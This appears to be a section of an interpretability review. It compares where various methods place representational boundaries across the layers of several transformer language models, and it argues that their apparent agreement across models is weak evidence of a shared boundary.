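### Do the boundaries coincide?

The table collects these locations together with those from earlier sections. Where a cell lists several depths, the descriptions follow the same order.

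| Fraction of depth | Model | Measure | What it marks | Basis for the location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.08 | GPT-2 Small | Cho and colleagues' comparison of dictionaries | Change of subspace | Found in the data |
| 0.11 | Median of eight trained models | Song and colleagues' document geometry | Change of geometry | Found, relative to later layers |
| 0.2, 0.6 | Gemma-2-2B | Laptev and colleagues' feature origins | Change in where features come from | Approximate ranges |
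| 0.2–0.6 | Llama-3-8B | Cheng and colleagues' dimension peak | Loss of surface and gain of semantic information | Found, with edges set by convention |
| 0.53–0.72 | OPT-6.7B | The same dimension peak | Loss of surface and gain of semantic information | Found, with edges set by convention |
| 0.20, 0.79 | Average of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models | Directions used for prediction | Change of subspace | Found, but two breakpoints assumed |
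| 0.25, 0.75 | GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pandey and colleagues' layer similarity | Change of direction | Exact quarters, with no detection method |
| 0.33–0.42, 0.83 | Vision transformer | Kapil and Upla's geometry and class probes | Change of geometry; gain of class information | Read from curves |
| 0.34 | Llama-3.1-8B | Liu and Deng's fewest token clusters | Loss of surface information | Found in the data |
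| 0.41, 0.44, 0.75 | Llama-3.1-8B | Qian and Scherrer's patching | English default; gain of semantic information; target language | Found, at one position |
| 0.47, 0.50, 0.71 | Gemma-3-4B | The same patching | The same three changes | Found, at one position |
| 0.56, 0.59, 0.88 | Qwen3.5-9B | The same patching | The same three changes | Found, at one position |
| 0.5, 0.9 | GPT-2, Pythia and other families | Lad and colleagues' neuron counts | Start of prediction; start of sharpening | Read from curves |
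| 0.50, 0.92 | GPT-2 XL | GPT-4's feature labels | Peaks of semantic and prediction features | Found, every fourth layer |

The apparent similarity of many figures across models is weak evidence of a common boundary. The table has 26 locations for language models. If they fell at random, at least one would be within 0.05 of any given depth away from the two ends about 94% of the time. Comparisons within one model are more informative.

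In GPT-2 Small, the break between dictionaries occurs at the layer whose deletion is catastrophic. Because the two methods are independent, this is the best-supported boundary in the table, but it marks the step from token embeddings to vectors with context. Pandey and colleagues' boundaries at layers 3 and 9 have no counterpart in the dictionaries, whose main directions remain closely aligned from layer 1 on. Individual vectors can rotate a long way while staying within the subspace those directions span.

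The measures of meaning agree best in GPT-2 XL, where features labelled semantic peak halfway through the network, the word-sense probe peaks in the middle, and prediction neurons begin to appear at about the same depth. The probe and the neuron counts use no SAE, so their agreement with the labels is evidence against the strong artefact reading. But a shared peak is compatible with a gradual rise and fall, and none of these measures shows a sudden change at that depth.

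In Llama-3.1-8B, dictionary features are furthest from the vocabulary at layer 11, and in patching experiments content becomes available to the last position at layer 14. These layers are close, but the dictionary result averages over tokens in all positions, while the patching result concerns only the end of a prompt. The dimension peak in the closely related Llama-3-8B covers both layers, but it is so wide that the overlap is only weak evidence of a connection.
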